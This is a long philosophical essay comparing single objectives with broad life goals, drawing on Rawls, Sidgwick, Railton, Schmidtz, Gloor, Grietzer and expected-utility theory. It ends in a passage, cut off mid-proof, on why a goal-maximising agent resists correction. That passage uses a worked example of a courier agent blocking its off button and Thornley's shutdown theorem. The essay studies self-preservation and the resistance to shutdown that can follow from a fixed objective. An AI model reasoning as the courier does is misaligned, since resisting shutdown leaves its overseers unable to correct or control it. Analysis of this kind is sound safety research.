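I think Rawls is right that deciding to pursue pleasure doesn't spare people from choosing among ends. His argument has less force against an artificial agent with a stipulated formula for measuring pleasure. A designer could build one that multiplies intensity by duration on a fixed scale, and it would have no more trouble choosing between concerts and walks than the courier has with parcels. But the designer would have to choose the scale, just as engineers choose how a self-driving car weighs comfort against safety.

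### What hedonists can say in reply

One reply is that all pleasures share one agreeable feeling and differ only in what accompanies it. The smell of roses is nothing like the taste of chocolate, but both may come with that feeling. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, thinks there is no such feeling. He writes that if it were the only thing of positive intrinsic value, we would have to conclude that "nothing intrinsically good has ever happened!"

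The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) is more cautious. People are not very reliable at introspection, and there is some evidence that concentrating on specific information competes with experiencing emotion, so trying to inspect a pleasure may weaken it. Sidgwick's failure to find a common feeling therefore doesn't prove there is none. The reply could still be right, but a hedonist needs some positive reason to believe that the common tone exists and comes in measurable amounts.

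Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude. On his view, to enjoy the sun on your skin is to take pleasure in the fact that you are feeling it. People take pleasure in very different things, but the attitude is always the same, and you can hold it more or less strongly. According to a review of his book *Pleasure and the Good Life*, what counts on this view is the intensity of the attitude, not the intensity of any sensation. Someone with Stoic tastes who felt no bodily pleasure, and was delighted about that, could therefore have a very pleasant life.

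This is a good answer to the point about kinds, if we can compare how pleased people are about different things. It doesn't help with duration, because the graduate still has to decide whether being delighted for two hours is better than being mildly pleased for five.

Pleasure may also not be an attitude of this sort. The review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone goes riding for exercise and doesn't enjoy it but is pleased to be getting the exercise. Feldman seems to treat enjoying an activity and being pleased that it is happening as one attitude to one fact, so on his view this rider would both have the attitude and lack it. Good moods are also a problem, because they may not be about anything. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that pleasure needn't feel like anything, and suggests giving the attitude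 a feel of its own. *Varieties of Hedonism in Feldman's Pleasure and the Good Life* (2007) similarly suggests that hedonists could appeal to a "feel" that isn't purely sensory. Either change would bring back the question of whether all pleasures share a common feel.

Some versions of hedonism that Feldman formulates also adjust a pleasure's value according to its object, so that enjoying someone's misfortune counts for less than enjoying their success. Such a view may fit our moral judgements better, but someone then has to decide how much pleasure outweighs a given amount of malice. The agent could still have a complete ranking, but the amount of pleasure alone wouldn't determine it.

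A hedonist may also say that all this proves only that pleasures are hard to measure. They could still have exact degrees, just as there is an exact number of starlings in Britain this morning, although nobody knows it. Sidgwick separates the assumption that every pleasure has a definite degree from the assumption that we can discover it. He thinks our chances of discovering it are modest, because we are probably always more in tune with some pleasures than with others, which biases our comparisons. The best we can do, he thinks, is repeat the comparisons in different moods and take an average. He also concedes that experience can't confirm that the definite degrees exist, since we can't feel two pleasures together exactly as we felt them separately.

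Measurement problems alone wouldn't defeat hedonism, and Rawls himself says that crude estimates are no real difficulty for it. But a count of starlings can be correct because there is a definite number of birds, whereas it isn't clear that any fact makes one ratio between the intensity of the concert's pleasure and the walk's the right one. The hedonist's best position may be that pleasure settles many choices but not all. If the concert lasted four hours instead of two, it would give more pleasure overall whether its pleasure was twice or three times as intense as the walk's.

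### The paradox of hedonism

Even if pleasures do have exact sizes and the graduate can estimate them perfectly, she may still do badly by always aiming at the greatest pleasure. Sidgwick calls this the fundamental paradox of hedonism, that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too predominant. Players usually don't care about winning before a game starts, but they have to start caring to enjoy it much. Scholars enjoy their work most when curiosity makes them forget themselves. Aiming at passive pleasures spoils them less, and a glutton can think about the pleasure of eating throughout dinner and still enjoy it.

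Suppose the graduate would get 10 units of pleasure from spending the evening with a friend if she went for the friend's sake. If she went for the pleasure, she would get only 6, because she would keep checking whether she was having a good time. Staying at home with a book would give her 7. If she calculates her expected pleasure each evening, she will correctly conclude that a visit would bring her 6, and will stay at home. Someone who goes because she likes the friend will get 10.

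The graduate's arithmetic is correct, but by calculating she has lost the best option, because the value of her evening depends on her reasons for going out. When the courier stopped to think, it lost a little time, but each parcel still counted for as much as before.

Sidgwick concludes that the pursuit of pleasure is self-limiting rather than self-defeating. A hedonist has to put pleasure out of mind to some extent, and he thinks this is fairly easy. People often become so attached to a means that they forget what it was for, so hedonists should be able to do this in moderation. A bored person may take up scientific work for something to do, find it irksome at first, and gradually come to care about the results. Sidgwick admits one exception, the special pleasure of complete self-sacrifice. A person who wants above all to be happy can't also be willing to give up happiness altogether, and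 so will miss this pleasure. Sidgwick thinks it is too rare to be much of an objection.

### Keeping the standard and changing the procedure

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, distinguishes two kinds of hedonism. Subjective hedonism is the view that a person should try, whenever possible, to work out which act will make them happiest, and then do it. Objective hedonism is the view that a person should do whatever will in fact make them happiest, even if this means not thinking about happiness. A sophisticated hedonist aims to lead the happiest life available, but isn't committed to subjective hedonism. Pleasure or happiness is then the standard for judging how well the person has lived, but may play little part in how they make decisions.

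If *D* is the set of ways of thinking that someone is psychologically able to adopt, and *H(d)* is the happiness of a life led in way *d*, the sophisticated hedonist wants

$$d^*\in\arg\max_{d\in D} H(d).$$

"Always calculate which act will make you happiest" is one member of *D*, and there is no guarantee that it is the best one.

Railton describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning makes him play badly. A professional advises him to think less about his performance and devote himself to the game. He does, and he comes to love tennis for its own sake and plays better. He would have given up the experiment if it hadn't worked, but he isn't deceiving himself, because he can both love the game and want to win. In the same way, the graduate could set out to become a more loyal friend. She would then often act for her friend's sake, without thinking of her own happiness. She would still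 try to meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition, that she wouldn't act as she does if it weren't compatible with leading the happiest life she could.

Railton argues that a commitment to a friend can be genuine without being unconditional. A parent may love both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, although at most one of these commitments can take priority when they conflict. Cocking and Oakley (1995) object to his parallel defence of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, but their objection applies here too. They think the problem lies in the conditions that govern the relationship, not only in the person's motives at the time. If your friend found out that you would leave as soon as your happiness required it, hearing that you never think about this might not be much comfort.

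*The Alienation Objection* describes another strategy, which is to treat concern for particular people as part of the single objective. Utilitarians can do this, because if you want everyone to be happy, your friend's happiness is part of what you want. But for a hedonist who wants only her own pleasure, a friend's happiness can only be a cause of that pleasure, unless she comes to care about something else.

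Once she does, her objective no longer settles each evening's choice as it settled the courier's route. Suppose that on one evening in ten her friend is in a foul mood, and a visit brings the graduate only 5 units of pleasure. As a loyal friend she goes anyway, although she would have got 7 from her book. Over ten evenings she gets 9 × 10 + 5 = 95 units, compared with 70 if she had calculated and stayed in every evening. She could get 97 by staying in on the bad evening, but only if she could identify it without returning to the habit that spoils the good ones.

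The argument that a maximiser has nothing left to choose assumed that it always takes the best action. The graduate doesn't always spend her evenings in the best way, although her way of living may well be the best one open to her. To predict what she will do tonight, an observer would need to know her loyalties as well as her objective and beliefs. When her friend wants to see her on the night of an important concert, she has to decide between friendship and music, much as she would if she had never been a hedonist.

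Railton thinks the happiest people may be those who would knowingly turn down a happier life for other values. If so, a sophisticated hedonist may have a reason to stop being one. This wouldn't refute objective hedonism as a standard, because the change would be right by that standard. But anyone who made the change would no longer have happiness as their single objective, and might later choose to be less happy.

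## How do broad life goals differ from a single objective?

Most people have never had a single objective. They want to do their jobs well, keep their friends and bring up their children properly, and if you ask what it is all for, they might say a good life. A good life is a broad life goal, meaning an aim that organises a life but leaves open what would count as achieving it. The courier can measure its success by counting parcels, but someone who wants a good life has to decide what to count, and may never finish deciding.

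### Dominant and inclusive ends

Aristotle thought that people live better with one end, as archers shoot better with a target, and that only a fool would fail to organise life around some end. Hardie (1965) argues in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* that Aristotle here confuses having a plan for your life with devoting it to one thing. Hardie calls an end dominant if a person subordinates every other end to it, and inclusive if it consists of several ends that the person pursues for their own sake.

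You form an inclusive end by noticing that some of your desires matter more to you than others, that some take more to satisfy, and that satisfying one may help or hinder another. Then you plan to achieve the most important ones as fully as you can. You can do this without a ruling passion, and Hardie thinks lives under one are rare. He suggests Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel as examples of ruling passions.

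Hardie thinks that Aristotle sometimes comes close to an inclusive end, but that his explicit view makes philosophy the dominant end. Even philosophy would not be worth the loss of everything else. Besides, someone who wants as much philosophy as possible must sometimes set it aside, because if philosophers never leave their schools to help run the state, there may soon be no state in which anyone can philosophise.

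Aristotle also says that we pursue things like honour and pleasure both for their own sake and for the sake of happiness. It is hard to see how both could be true if happiness is a separate thing that they produce. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, answers that happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves, so you can pursue one both for its own sake and as a part of happiness. Judson (2009), in *John Lloyd Ackrill*, quotes Ackrill's example of a golfer. You putt for the sake of playing golf, and you play golf for the sake of a good holiday, but putting isn't something you have to finish before the golf can start. Ackrill believed that Aristotle treats happiness as an inclusive end in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and that the praise of contemplation in the last book is inconsistent with this.

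The golf example shows how ends can fit together, but not how much of each to have. If you have one afternoon left and could either play golf or swim, knowing that both belong in a good holiday doesn't help you choose. Hardie thinks Aristotle's official account of deliberation, as a search for means, leaves out the thinking needed here. Aristotle discusses this kind of thinking elsewhere, when he asks how much disgrace a person should accept for how good a result. One of his examples is Alcmaeon, who killed his mother on his father's instructions rather than face death. Aristotle thinks this was obviously wrong. Killing her may have been an effective means of staying alive, but Alcmaeon needed to work out what he shouldn't do even to stay alive.

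### Does serving one end disfigure a person?

Rawls also treats happiness as an inclusive end. People become happy by carrying out a plan of life that orders all their aims, and happiness isn't a further aim alongside them. This is why people who devote themselves to a cause can be happy without trying to be.

When aims conflict, Rawls recommends looking for a more revealing description of what you want. Suppose you can't decide between a holiday in Paris and one in Rome. You may realise that you mainly want to study certain styles of art, and that Paris is better for all of them. Or you may find that one city has the church you most want to visit and the other has the museum, so the description doesn't settle the choice. Rawls thinks careful description can reduce the number of such choices but can't eliminate them.

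A dominant end would eliminate them, but Rawls thinks it would disfigure the self, because a person has many aims and would be subordinating them all to one for the sake of system. He concedes that this doesn't strictly violate the principles of rational choice, but says it still strikes us as irrational, "or more likely as mad." Reidy explains that Rawls is preparing to argue that justice is compatible with the good and happiness of the people who live under it. A dominant end would make that hard to show, because by definition it would take precedence over justice whenever the two conflicted.

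A single-minded life doesn't always look disfigured. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no wife, children, job, hobbies or home, and lived out of a shabby suitcase and a plastic bag. He published about fifteen hundred papers and lived to be eighty-three. Schmidtz is more worried about a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to find anything else important. Such a person may be fully satisfied and still have less to live for than he could have had, and if he tires of chess he will have nothing to live for. But that may never happen, and we can't assume he would be better off if someone made him stop, because people grow into their own choices more easily than into those others make for them.

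Rawls's objection therefore seems strongest against people who have other aims and suppress them. It is weaker against someone who never cared much about anything but mathematics, and it doesn't apply to the courier, who has no other aims to suppress.

### Working out what a broad goal means

Suppose the graduate who once had to choose between the law and the orchestra now has a fifteen-year-old daughter and wants to be a good parent. Her daughter asks to go camping for a week with three friends and no adults.

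The mother can look up how far the campsite is from a hospital, and she already knows how sensible the friends are. Even if she knew every fact of this kind, she might still not know what a good parent would do. She should say no if being a good parent means keeping her child safe, but yes if it means bringing up a child who can manage without her.

So she tests both ideas against cases she is sure about. She is glad she let her daughter learn to cycle, which a parent who cared only about safety would never have done. But a parent who cared only about independence might have let a six-year-old walk home alone across a main road, which would have been reckless. She decides that a good parent lets a child take risks the child understands and could recover from. She can look for means only now that she has decided this. She finds out whether the campsite has a phone signal, buys a first-aid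 kit and agrees on a time for her daughter to ring each evening.

This is specification, the reasoning that settles what a vague end amounts to. Wiggins reads Aristotle as treating it as a partly intellectual problem that belongs to practical wisdom. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai's "Deliberation Is of Ends" had defended a bolder view in the early 1960s. Roughly, he thought that even choosing a means usually makes us ask how much the end matters compared with other things we value. The mother would face that question if the only safe campsite cost more than the family could afford.

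Henry Richardson developed the idea in a dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, and later in a book. On his account, roughly, a narrower end specifies a broader one if whatever satisfies the narrower end also satisfies the broader one, and the narrower end adds relevant detail about what to do, when, how or for whom. The mother can't deduce her rule about risks from "be a good parent", because that phrase contains nothing about risks. The rule isn't a means either, because following it is part of being a good parent, not something that causes her to be one later.

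The danger is that people will specify their goals however they like. A tired parent could decide that good parents let their children watch television all evening. Richardson answers that a specification has to fit with the person's other ends and convictions. This parent would probably criticise a neighbour who did the same, and wouldn't have thought of the rule on a less tiring day. This test is useful, but a selfish parent with consistently low standards could pass it.

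In some of her decisions, the mother may only be estimating how much good parenting each option contains, just as the courier might try to find out whether a road is open. If the campsite floods every August, saying yes would be a mistake. But suppose that two mothers know all the same facts, and one ends up putting a little more weight on safety and the other on independence. Unless one of them must have made a mistake, there was no exact quantity for them to estimate, and each has partly decided what her goal is.

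Schmidtz makes a different objection, that deliberating about the parts of an end isn't the same as deliberating about the end. If you want some exercise, you can consider whether to run two miles or use an exercise bike without considering whether to exercise. Similarly, the mother never asks whether to be a good parent. This is a fair point, but her case is less clear than the runner's. A run and a bike ride both count as exercise before you choose between them, whereas her choice affects what she will count as good parenting from then on.

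### Ends that you achieve by acquiring other ends

Schmidtz thinks that people can also deliberate about which ends to have, using only ordinary reasoning about means. His example is Kate, who as a teenager wants a career but has no idea which. He calls an aim like hers a "maieutic" end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends. She decides to become a surgeon. That gives her a career, and in time she comes to care about surgery for its own sake.

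Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so Kate can want to be a surgeon for its own sake even if she chose surgery in order to have a career. Schmidtz himself may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but he wouldn't necessarily stop wanting to write when he retired. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. Her teenage aim of finding a career is different, because she can no longer pursue it once she has found one.

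Kate may still have the more general aim of having things to live for, though, and surgery might be just a means to that. Schmidtz answers that people can have so much to live for that they should turn down new projects. A simpler reply is that if Kate cared about surgery only as a way of having something to live for, it wouldn't give her much to live for. She would be like the hedonist who visits a friend only for the pleasure.

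Schmidtz doesn't think there is a formula for how she should compare surgery with the alternatives, but he suggests some things to look for. An end should use her talents, which counts against jazz guitar, because all her friends find her playing intolerable. It should also be difficult enough, since nobody would bother to build model ships if each took only a moment. And it helps if other people depend on her. The most important end isn't always the best one to choose, since coaching children's football may give someone more to live for than feeling overwhelmed by world hunger.

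These considerations may leave Kate with several eligible careers. If waiting is starting to harm her prospects, Schmidtz thinks she should pick one and hope to grow into it. Unlike picking a can of soup, this choice will change what she has reason to do later. After ten years as a surgeon, she will have skills, patients and attachments that she wouldn't have had as an astronaut.

Kate also differs from Railton's sophisticated hedonist, who acquires new ends but keeps happiness as the standard for judging the whole arrangement. Kate can't use her original aim to judge whether she should have chosen surgery or something else, because any career would have satisfied it.

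Schmidtz argues that a person's ends can support one another without resting on any end that the person simply has to accept. We begin with a biological drive to survive. Having something to live for strengthens our will to survive, so the drive gives us a reason to acquire ends. Once we have them, we have reason to survive in order to pursue them. He compares the original drive to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind. This story plausibly explains how someone could come to have reasons for each of their choices, but it also fits a person who lives for revenge. Schmidtz concedes that he has shown only how it can be rational to *choose* an end, not that the end itself is rational.

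### Gloor's life goals

Lukas Gloor, a researcher who writes about ethics, uses "life goal" in a narrower sense than people usually do. He defines one as "a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset." A terminal objective is simply an end, and having an optimising mindset towards it involves three habits:

1. The person tries to prevent changes to the objective, or to the intention of pursuing it.
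2. The person cares about it everywhere, and not only at work or within some narrow role.
3. The person looks for more efficient ways to pursue it, such as learning new skills or changing their own psychology.

Gloor calls objectives that people pursue without this mindset "life plans". A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives at the hospital but never consider whether a different career, or giving money to fight poverty, would save more. On Gloor's account, saving lives is then a life plan and not a life goal. People can usually change a life plan and see the change as personal growth. Changing a life goal in Gloor's sense is more of a rupture, and people who have done it may say that their past self feels like a different person. From the point of view of the old goal, it is a failure of self-protection. (The same habit of guarding a goal is what worries people who want to be able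 to correct artificial agents.)

A goal can be broad without being a life goal in Gloor's sense, because breadth depends on how much the goal leaves open, while Gloor's definition concerns how the person holds it. The mother's goal would be a life goal if, for example, she turned down a promotion because she expected the job to make her care less about her daughter. If she is a devoted parent but never thinks about such effects, it is a life plan. Someone could also adopt all three habits towards a very narrow objective, such as delivering parcels.

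Gloor distinguishes life goals that focus on outcomes from those that focus on what he calls a trajectory. Suppose you have the outcome-focused goal of having as many happy days as possible. If there were any chance of living for an extremely long time, almost all of your possible happy days would lie in the distant future, so you should treat the next few decades mainly as a chance to make your survival more likely. Gloor observes that this can feel like living for someone else, because only your distant future self would benefit.

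Gloor suggests that Achilles wanted to be the bravest warrior rather than to maximise his fame. If he had wanted to maximise his fame, he should have considered whether each battle was worth the risk, since he needed to survive enough of them to make his name. The bravest warrior wouldn't stop to do that. Achilles was trying to live up to an ideal, and Gloor thinks that people who want to be good parents or partners do something similar. They act as if someone were judging their character and reasoning as well as their results.

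Gloor says he isn't entirely satisfied with this account and wonders whether the imagined judge gives a score or only a pass or fail. If the judge gives an exact score, the mother should always look for the option that scores highest. But if the judge only passes or fails her, she could pass by helping with homework this evening or by taking her daughter swimming, and her goal wouldn't favour either.

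A life goal in Gloor's sense can also be indirectly specified, giving a recipe for finding the objective. For example, someone might resolve to act on whatever they would conclude after thinking about their goals for a long time in ideal conditions. They don't yet know what they would conclude, and Gloor warns that there may not be a unique answer. Several goals might still seem acceptable after that reflection, and small differences in where the person started could determine which they chose.

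Gloor thinks that people choose between life goals much as they choose between weekends. If you can't decide whether to go skiing or stay at home, you imagine both and try out different descriptions. Staying at home might be warm and cosy or lazy and boring, and skiing might be cold and tiring or a chance to practise Stoicism. You may know which weekend would bring more happiness and still be undecided, because you are also deciding what kind of life you want to lead. He says that adopting a life goal requires being satisfied with the decision when you make it, even if you don't predict that the goal will make you happiest.

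Gloor applies this to personal hedonism, the goal of maximising one's own happiness. Anyone considering it should think about what it would be like to live with, as well as about abstract thought experiments. A hedonist's relationships would all be placeholders "until something better comes along", which Gloor thinks many people could accept but others couldn't. Railton would reply that a sophisticated hedonist needn't think about friends in this way. But Gloor's remark also applies to the choice to become a hedonist. You can't make that choice just by working out how much pleasure it would bring unless you have already decided that only pleasure matters.

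### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Erdős seems to have had one goal, but it is hard to say what quantity he was trying to increase. Mathematicians admire strong theorems, elegant proofs, clear explanations and useful definitions, and a piece of work may have only some of these merits. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that the very best mathematics is also part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to later ones. People sometimes sense that such work is "on to something" before they can explain why. Tao also finds it remarkable that work with one of these merits tends to lead to work with the others.

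Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), an essay about how to design AI agents, argues that people act rationally by taking part in practices, not by aiming at goals. A practice, in his sense, is a network of actions, habits, standards and resources in which actions that do well by the practice's standards tend to lead to more such actions. His slogan is "promote *x* *x*-ingly". For example, a good mathematician promotes mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness by being kind.

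One could say that Tao's mathematician aims at a large number of elegant proofs, strong theorems and so on, and that an instinct for promising problems is a means of getting them. But Grietzer thinks that if the different merits keep producing one another, this is evidence that they belong to a single kind of excellence, which is worth caring about for its own sake.

The facts that Tao describes fit both interpretations. To choose between them, we would need to know what mathematicians would do if excellent mathematics and the future of mathematics came apart. Grietzer thinks they rarely do. Let *M* be the set of mathematical actions open to someone, and *x(a)* the excellence of action *a*. In ordinary circumstances, he claims,

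$$\arg\max_{a\in M} x(a)\;\approx\;\arg\max_{a\in M}\mathbb{E}[\text{total later excellence}\mid a].$$

The most excellent mathematics you could do is roughly the mathematics that would do most for later mathematics. This claim covers only mathematical actions, because other actions, such as robbing a bank to pay for a new institute, might do more.

Grietzer gives an exception. Suppose a billionaire promises to donate $100 billion to mathematical research if the leading mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. Long division is not an excellent mathematical action, but here it would do more for mathematics than any theorem. Most of Lurie's colleagues would surely want him to do it. This suggests that mathematicians care about the future of their subject as well as about practising it well, and that they will reason about means in the ordinary way when the stakes are high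 enough.

Grietzer argues that people should not always do whatever they think would most help their practice, because they are often wrong about what it needs. A scientist who is sure of a theory could spread it by fraud, bribery or threats. If every scientist did this, the most ruthless would win, whether or not their theories were true. When scientists try to persuade one another only by doing good science, other scientists have a chance to catch their mistakes. This is a good reason for people to limit themselves to scientific methods, but a sufficiently thoughtful maximiser could also follow that rule because doing so produces the most truth.

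It can also be hard to tell what counts as acting mathematically. Writing out a proof counts, but it is less clear whether a mathematician is acting mathematically when she takes the bus to the office or buys amphetamines to concentrate. Grietzer thinks these questions are difficult but meaningful. He suggests that activities like raising money for mathematics or building offices for mathematicians are "support practices" with their own standards. So "promote mathematics mathematically" is itself a broad goal that someone has to specify.

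Kindness and honesty have no territory of their own, since people can be kind or unkind while doing almost anything. For these qualities, Grietzer proposes a decision rule, which one can write as

$$V(a)=f\big(x(a)\big)+g\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid a]\big).$$

Here *x(a)* is the kindness of the action and *X* is the total kindness of everything the agent does afterwards. Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. For example, *f* could be the action's kindness on a scale from 0 to 10, and *g* could be one point for every 100 units of later kindness, up to 3 points.

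Suppose a mother is exhausted and her daughter wants help with an essay. She could help all evening. She could apologise, go to bed early and be better company for the rest of the month. Or she could blackmail someone for a place on a full course on patience, which would make her much kinder for years.

| | Kindness now | Later kindness | Points for later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help all evening | 9 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
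| Go to bed early | 8 | 250 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Blackmail | 1 | 5,000 | 3 | 4 |

Under Grietzer's rule, the mother goes to bed early because she gives up a little kindness now for a useful amount later. An agent that simply added up all its kindness would blackmail someone for a place on the course. The mother never would, however well it worked, because later kindness can add at most 3 points and blackmail takes away at least 7 now.

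Grietzer's examples support the claim that people often care about how they bring something about as part of caring about the thing itself. They give less support to his stronger claim that rational people don't have goals at all, which goes too far because someone running for a train plainly has one.

### Can one utility function describe all of this?

Grietzer's rule gives every action a number and recommends the action with the highest, so the mother may seem to be maximising a single objective too, only a more complicated one than the courier's. Decision theorists have a famous result about when an agent can be described this way.

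In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives known probabilities to a set of outcomes. They showed that the agent's preferences need to satisfy four conditions, or axioms. Two of these are familiar: the preferences must be complete, leaving no two lotteries unranked, and transitive. The other two concern mixtures of lotteries:

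- Continuity: if the agent prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, there is some mixture of *L* and *N* that it likes exactly as much as *M*.
- Independence: if it prefers *L* to *M*, it also prefers a gamble between *L* and *N* to a gamble between *M* and *N* with the same odds.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that

$$L\succeq M\iff \sum_i p_L(o_i)\,u(o_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i p_M(o_i)\,u(o_i).$$

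The agent then chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of *u*. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The theorem doesn't establish that anyone satisfies the axioms. When the graduate couldn't rank the law against the orchestra, her preferences were incomplete, so no such function represented them. The money pump is one argument that she ought to have had complete preferences, but it isn't decisive. Grietzer's rule can also violate independence if we read it literally, because it applies *g* to an average instead of averaging the values of *g*, though that would be easy to change.

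People also violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. He also asked them to choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the second. If *u* depends only on the money, the first choice implies that

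$$0.11\,u(1)>0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0),$$

and the second choice implies the reverse. No function can do both.

The contradiction depends on treating amounts of money as the only outcomes. Someone might reasonably say that going home with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than doing so after losing a long shot. If these are two different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. So the axioms restrict what an agent can do only when something else restricts how we describe the outcomes.

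If nothing restricts which functions count as objectives, we can find one that any agent maximises. We can treat each complete history of what happens as an outcome, and give it the value 1 if the agent always acts in it as it actually would, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible score by behaving exactly as it does. The same method works for the courier, the mother and a rock.

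Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, objects that economists can always explain a surprising choice by adding something to utility, because nobody can observe it. If someone takes $4 when $5 is on offer, perhaps they enjoy losing. If a customer prefers steak to fish on one visit to a restaurant and fish to steak on the next, perhaps they saw a television report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson quotes Paul Samuelson, who recognised in 1937 that utility maximisation might be compatible with every type of observable behaviour. Hodgson argues that the theory might be false, and so is not a tautology, but that no observation could show that people aren't maximising anything.

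That is right about the theory when it places no restrictions on outcomes. A more specific theory, such as one that assumes people care only about money, can fail, and Allais's choices are evidence against it. As Hodgson says, much of such a theory's content then comes from the additional assumptions.

Hodgson also argues that utility maximisers can't be altruists, because altruism may leave people worse off overall, and a maximiser never chooses what gives it less utility. This doesn't follow if utility only represents what someone prefers. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may prefer to do so and still be worse off. Hodgson's argument does work against economists who think she must get enough of a warm glow to make up for losing the kidney.

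Grietzer accepts that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function, and that people who follow practices may count as maximising expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. He thinks that the function would look unnatural and that a useful distinction remains. He calls an agent a consequentialist if its evaluation of a whole history of the world depends very little on whether it performs the action it is considering, when everything else stays the same. The courier fits this definition, giving the same score to two histories that contain the same deliveries and differ only in which road the courier drove down. The mother does not, because she gives very different scores to two histories that contain the same amount of later kindness and differ only in whether she blackmailed someone.

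This distinction is a matter of degree, and sometimes it is hard to imagine changing an action while everything else stays the same. But it gives a clear answer about the courier and the mother, which the mere existence of a utility function doesn't.

### Describing an agent and reasoning from an objective

Defenders of utility maximisation often say they aren't describing how anyone reasons. Hodgson quotes Herbert Gintis and Dirk Helbing, who write that the rational choice model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences" and deny that it represents people as *trying* to maximise anything. The economist Gordon Tullock was willing to treat organisms from bacteria to bears as if they had textbook utility functions, though nobody thinks bacteria use such functions to reason.

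A description like this can be very useful, because a short formula that fits thousands of a bear's choices will probably predict the next one, whatever is going on inside the bear. A function over complete histories can't be used this way, because you would need to know what the agent was going to do before you could write the function down.

Suppose an observer has recorded every decision a mother made in bringing up her daughter, and has found a function that fits them all. The daughter is now nineteen and wants to leave university to join a band. Many other functions fit the same record, and they differ on whether encouraging her scores higher than talking her out of it. The observer may still make a good guess, since people are often predictable. But the mother can't decide by consulting the function, because it summarises her past decisions and she is trying to work out what being a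 good parent requires now that her daughter is an adult.

If a ferry company opens a new route, the courier doesn't have this problem. It may need to find out how often the ferry sails and how many parcels it can carry, but it already knows what would make the ferry better than Route B. The argument that a maximiser's action is already settled depends on the agent having an objective before it chooses, and on that objective applying to options it has never considered. The mother would have such an objective only if she had already decided how much safety, independence and the rest should count in every possible situation. If she hasn't, the observer can't record her decision until she makes it.

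## Why might an agent with one objective resist being corrected?

The courier's objective also applies to situations that nobody had in mind when they set it, such as having an off switch. Suppose the courier expects to deliver 100 parcels today if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off. There is a 0.5 chance that the owner will do so. The courier can block the switch, but this takes long enough that it would deliver one fewer parcel.

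| | Owner presses (0.5) | Owner doesn't press (0.5) | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block the button | 99 | 99 | 99 |

A courier that maximises expected parcels will block its off button whenever *pV* > *c*, where *V* is the number of parcels it would deliver if left running, *p* is the probability that its owner presses the button, and *c* is the number of parcels it loses by blocking. This assumes that blocking always works. If *V* = 100, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the courier expects to deliver 99 parcels if it blocks the button and 50 if it doesn't, so it blocks. It would still block the button even if it lost 49 parcels by doing so. If *p* were only 0.01, both actions would give 99 expected parcels, and the courier could choose either.

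The courier blocks the button because more parcels arrive if it does, which is also why it takes Route B. It does this without valuing its own survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

A small change to the objective can reverse the result. Suppose it counts every parcel that arrives, whoever carries it, and the owner plans to replace the courier with a faster van that would deliver 120. Leaving the button alone is then worth 110 parcels, and blocking it is worth 99. If the courier could get itself switched off by giving up one parcel, it would do so, because that would be worth 119. An owner who wanted to decide when to retire the courier might object to this too.

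The courier may resist correction even if it understands its owner. It may know that the owner wants to stop it because it has been driving too fast past a school, but this knowledge doesn't change the values in the table, which depend only on parcels.

### Thornley's theorem

An agent can have this problem without being a maximiser like the courier. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability *g*. The agent can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises it to *h*. These actions affect only whether the agent shuts down, not how well things go after it shuts down or after it stays on.

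Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it predicts would follow.
3. It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to interfere with the button. (It may care a great deal whether anyone presses it.)
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind moving some probability from one to the other.
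5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. It prefers one prospect to another if and only if it also prefers a better chance of getting the first instead of the second.

According to the First Theorem, if such an agent prefers what it expects from continuing to run over what it expects from shutting down, it will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to get the button pressed.

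The proof first shows that we can ignore what the agent did about the button. Its future after preventing a press differs from its future after leaving the button alone only in that action. By assumption 3, the agent doesn't care about this difference, and assumption 4 extends this to futures that involve chance. So we can write *U* for the agent's prospects if the button stays unpressed and *P* for its prospects if someone presses the button, whichever action the agent took.

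Since the agent thinks a step ahead, it treats its three actions as three gambles:

$$\text{Prevent}=fP+(1-f)U,\quad \text{Leave}=gP+(1-g)U,\quad \text{Cause}=hP+(1-h)U,$$

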